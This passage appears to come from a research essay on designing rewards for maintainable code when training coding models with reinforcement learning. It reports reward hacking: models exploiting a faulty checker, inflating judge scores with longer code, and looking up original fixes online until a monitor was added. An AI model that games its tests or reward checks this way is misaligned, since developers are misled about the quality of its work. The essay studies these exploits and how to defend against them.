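| Judge's score (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 4.48 | 4.51 |

Training reduced the number of issues by a third but barely changed the other measures. The second model showed the same pattern. Kadam compared training with best-of-four sampling for both models on complexity, the judge's score and two security benchmarks. Seven of the eight comparisons showed no significant difference.

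Kadam and a colleague also rated a sample of 440 programs for readability and maintainability on a five-point scale. Ratings for every technique were within 0.19 points of those for best-of-four sampling, and none of the differences was significant. The sample covered four models and up to eleven techniques, so probably only about 20 programs came from the models trained by reinforcement learning, too few to detect a modest improvement.

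Across the whole sample, Kadam's ratings fell consistently as the number of analyser issues rose, with a correlation of −0.81. An issue count that is informative about ordinary programs can still be a poor reward. A low count may be a sign of a careful author, but a model trained to lower the count can do so without doing the other things that careful authors do. Kadam cites a user study in which human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that satisfied the analyser CodeQL.

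### Reward models and rubrics

A reward model can learn from people's preferences without anyone having to write down rules. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, trained a family of reward models for code on more than 350,000 pairs of programs. The pairs cover five criteria, one of which combines readability and maintainability. Given two versions with scores a and b, the estimated chance that the first is better is:

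chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

Training adjusts the scores to make the preferred version more likely to win.

On pairs that test readability and maintainability, the largest Themis model chose the preferred version of the code 87.6% of the time, and the 4-billion-parameter Themis model did so 84.5% of the time. Athene-RM, a general-purpose reward model with 70 billion parameters, did so 75.5% of the time. These figures are high for a quality that many judges assess poorly, but they depend on what counts as the preferred version. Of the 1,499 test pairs, 1,371 come from commits that language models had classified as improvements in code style, and the preferred version in these pairs is the later one. The other 128 are maintainability fixes that CodeQL had verified.

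The labels reflect real decisions, since maintainers merged each of those commits. However, every commit changed only one file, so the reward model had little chance to learn about a tax rate repeated across a project, or a warning function whose callers make assumptions about it. Paul and colleagues measure how well the reward model ranks existing code, not whether a coding model trained on its scores would write more maintainable code. Kadam's review of 628 studies lists reward models among the least studied sources of quality signals.

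A rubric can be much more specific. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, have an agent explore a project before the change and write a list of yes-or-no criteria for that task. Each criterion has a weight of 1, 2 or 3. A judge model then reads a patch and marks each criterion, without running anything:

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

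A rubric for the `LOG_WARNING` task might require that the function prints the prefix (weight 3), that all warnings go to standard error (3), that every line of a message uses the stream the function returns (2), and that the patch contains no unrelated edits (1). Both versions pass the tests, but the preferred version would score 1, while Claude's would fail the third criterion and score 7 ÷ 9 = 0.78. With that criterion, the judge doesn't have to anticipate that someone will later redirect the warnings, because the rubric's writer has already done so.

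The difficulty is getting an agent to think of that criterion. Gerek and colleagues' rubrics cover which files a patch edits, whether it does what the task asks, whether it causes collateral damage, and how the program should behave, but not maintainability. They also used test results both to tune the instructions for writing rubrics and to validate the scores. In random pairs of one passing and one failing patch from the same task, the passing patch scored higher about 83% of the time.

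Checking a rubric's agreement with tests is a reasonable way to validate a substitute for tests, but it can't show that the rubric measures anything that tests miss. Scores for collateral damage alone rank the passing patch first only 58% of the time. These scores may be noisy, or they may reflect something valuable that the tests don't measure, and their agreement with tests can't show which.

Rubrics written by an agent are cheap, with a median cost of 25 cents to write one and half a cent to judge a patch. Writing a rubric for one task and judging eight solutions with it would therefore cost about 29 cents, and judging eight more would add about 4 cents. By comparison, FrontierCode's maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, including its rubric. The agent-written rubrics are less accurate. Nearly 18% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch, and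 9% of the projects' own human patches scored below 0.5. Generating a new rubric for the same task changed a patch's score by about 0.11 on average, but this matters less in training if every solution in a group is scored with the same rubric.

Gerek and colleagues use rubrics only for evaluation, but *Orchard* (2026), which describes an open-source framework for training agents, includes one in the reward for coding tasks. A judge model grades seven aspects of the agent's work. Six concern how well the agent tested its own patch, and together they carry 0.85 of the weight. The remaining 0.15 is for the patch itself, which should be minimal, fix the root cause and stay within files the agent has read. An agent that thoroughly tests a poor patch can earn far more from this rubric than one that writes an excellent patch and doesn't test it.

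The judge's scores rose during training, as expected, since the training rewarded them. Asking for minimal patches may also work against good design. If nine functions in a billing program already hard-code a tax rate of 0.2, hard-coding it in a tenth is a smaller patch than moving the rate into a shared constant.

### Rewarding code that resembles human code

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, avoid defining quality at all. Their method, VARL, trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell human solutions from the coding model's. The reward is:

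reward = (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) × estimated probability that a person wrote the solution

The coding model gets a higher reward when its code passes the tests and the discriminator classifies that code as human-written. The discriminator also keeps training, so a trick that once led it to misclassify code may soon stop working.

Damani and colleagues tried this on code as well as on stories. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 22,000 examples of buggy Python programs from programming contests, along with the fixes people had made. Accuracy on 500 new examples rose from 50% to 65%. Ordinary training on tests also raised accuracy, but that model tended to rewrite the whole program, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. VARL's fixes were about as small as the human ones. With the discriminator as the only reward, the fixes stayed small but accuracy did not improve.

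A small fix is usually easier to review, but Damani and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired programs were easier to maintain. Contest programs are also a poor model of maintainable code. Training the discriminator on well-maintained projects would make more sense, although it would reward the bad practices in those projects along with the good ones. The discriminator could even penalize the model for a design better than any a person would have written.

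Damani and colleagues point out that multiplying the test result by the human-likeness score removes the need to choose weights. Code that fails the tests gets no reward, however human it looks. But some trade-off between correctness and human-likeness remains, because the average reward is the pass rate times the average human-likeness of the passing solutions. Suppose one way of writing code passes 90% of the time with a human-likeness of 0.5, and another passes 80% of the time with 0.6. Their average rewards are 0.45 and 0.48, so the less reliable method gets the higher reward. Developers who cared more about correctness would still need to adjust the formula.

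The discriminator may also help when the tests are weak. Damani and colleagues trained models on arithmetic puzzles with a deliberately faulty checker. A model rewarded only by the checker learned to exploit it. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with little cheating, presumably because the exploits didn't look like anything a person would write.

### Rewarding the success of later changes

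The most direct approach would be to reward a model when its code proves easy to change. After the model submits a patch, a separate agent could attempt several further changes to the resulting code:

reward = (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) × share of later changes that succeed

This reward would not require anyone to define good design. A warning written the way Claude wrote it would lose reward when a later task redirected the warnings. A search found no published training run that uses a reward like this. The closest equivalent is EvoScore, which Chen and colleagues use only to evaluate agents.

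One obstacle is the extra computation. If a model writes eight solutions to each task and an agent attempts three later changes to each, training needs 32 agent runs per task instead of 8. The results would also be noisy. In the earlier invented example, an organised program left an 80% chance of success on the next change and a quick one 70%. With one attempt on each, the organised program does better 24% of the time and worse 14% of the time, and they tie in the other 62%. Its advantage would show reliably only over a great many tasks. Measuring the later agent's effort, for example in steps or edits, would give more information per attempt, though some agents work longer because they are thorough.

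Working out what caused a later failure is harder. The next change may have been difficult, the agent may have made a mistake, or the inherited code may have been badly designed or wrong. GRPO accounts for differences in difficulty if every solution in a group faces the same later changes, much as in SWE-Maintain's paired runs. Repeating the attempts would average out the agent's mistakes.

Separating bad design from hidden bugs is much harder. If most later failures come from bugs, as in SWE-Maintain, more thorough tests could teach a model the same thing for much less money. To separate the two, developers could score later changes only for code that passes a very thorough test suite. But if SWE-Maintain's results are typical of small patches, little difference would remain to reward. The approach seems better suited to larger tasks, where the agent has more to design.

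The cause of a failure is even harder to find when one model makes a long series of changes. A decision in the first change could cause a failure at the fifth, and a single score for the whole series doesn't show which change was responsible. Developers could rerun the series with only the first change replaced, but that multiplies the computation again.

Someone also has to choose the later changes. If they come from the project's history, their tests may expect names and functions that the original developers happened to create. If another model invents them, the coding model may learn which sorts of change to expect, and could build likely features before anyone asks for them. In SWE-Maintain, agents sometimes completed the next task early, and Pan and colleagues excluded those cases from part of their analysis. A training reward would need a similar rule, or a penalty for unrequested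 features. Having several different agents make the later changes would make it harder for the model to learn a style that suits only one of them, though its code might still not suit people.

### What developers disclose about their rewards

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes the rewards behind Alibaba's Qwen models in more detail than Cursor gives for Composer 2. It assesses rewards by whether they are cheap enough to use at scale, reflect what the user really wants, and are hard for a model to exploit. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of what users want. Judge models cover more but are easier to exploit, and expert review is too expensive to use at scale.

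For web pages, the Qwen Team first had a judge model grade screenshots and source code against a checklist of about 26 items per task. Only 7% of the items were in the "technical" category, which seems the most likely to cover the code itself. In training, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team then tried a judge that scores recordings of software using the page, clicking buttons and filling in forms. Models trained with this judge did better on test tasks, and their code length stayed stable.

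This fix would not work for maintainability because it bases the reward mainly on what the page does when it runs. A maintainability reward has to depend on the source code or on what happens when someone changes it, and the earlier judge was vulnerable when reading source code.

The Qwen Team also trains on feedback from senior engineers at its company. A judge model labelled more than 535,000 exchanges between the engineers and a coding assistant by whether the engineer seemed satisfied. These engineers work with the code afterwards, so their complaints could include poor design. But 57% of the negative responses were about errors in carrying out the task and 21% were about misunderstandings, leaving 22% for everything else. Feedback within a conversation also comes too early to reflect problems that appear months later. Training on the engineers' feedback raised scores on five benchmarks,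 including SWE-bench Verified (from 54.2% to 59.8%), but none of these benchmarks measures maintainability separately.

For entire projects written from scratch, the team uses an agent that inspects the code, runs its own tests and gives an overall score. The team refined the agent's instructions by checking how well its scores matched the results of each project's original tests. As with Gerek and colleagues' rubrics, this tuning could make the agent a good substitute for missing tests, but it provides no evidence that the agent recognises good design.

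### Checks for a maintainability reward

Developers can run some checks on the reward before training by scoring programs whose correct ranking they already know. An empty program should get no reward, and a clean program that fails its tests should score below a working one with minor faults. The programs should also include pairs that behave identically and have similar lengths, such as the two forms of the `LOG_WARNING` code, or the billing program with and without a shared tax rate. The better-designed version in each pair should score higher.

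After training, the improvement should appear on a measure that the reward did not use. Kadam found that only 70 of 628 studies measured any quality other than the one they targeted. If the reward comes from an analyser, the independent measure could be developers' blind choices between programs. If it comes from a judge model, a second judge model is not enough, because the two may have the same biases.

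The trained model should also beat best-of-n sampling from the original model with the same number of attempts, which is a demanding standard. When Kadam compared 66 published techniques for improving code quality with best-of-n sampling on one model, only one technique was significantly better at its main goal, about as many as chance alone would produce.

A reward that passes these checks at the start may fail them later, because the model keeps finding new ways to score well. When the Qwen Team trained models using tests as the reward, some models looked up the original fix online. The team added a monitor that penalises such behaviour, and regularly reviewed new attempts so that it could update the list of forbidden tricks. Exploits that passed the tests fell from 28.6% of attempts to 0.6%. Developers who reward maintainability would need a similar routine, with people regularly reading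 the programs that score highest.

The most convincing check of a maintainability reward would be to take working programs from models trained with and without it, give them to developers who don't know which is which, and measure how long they take to make the same changes to each. None of the reward studies described here did this.
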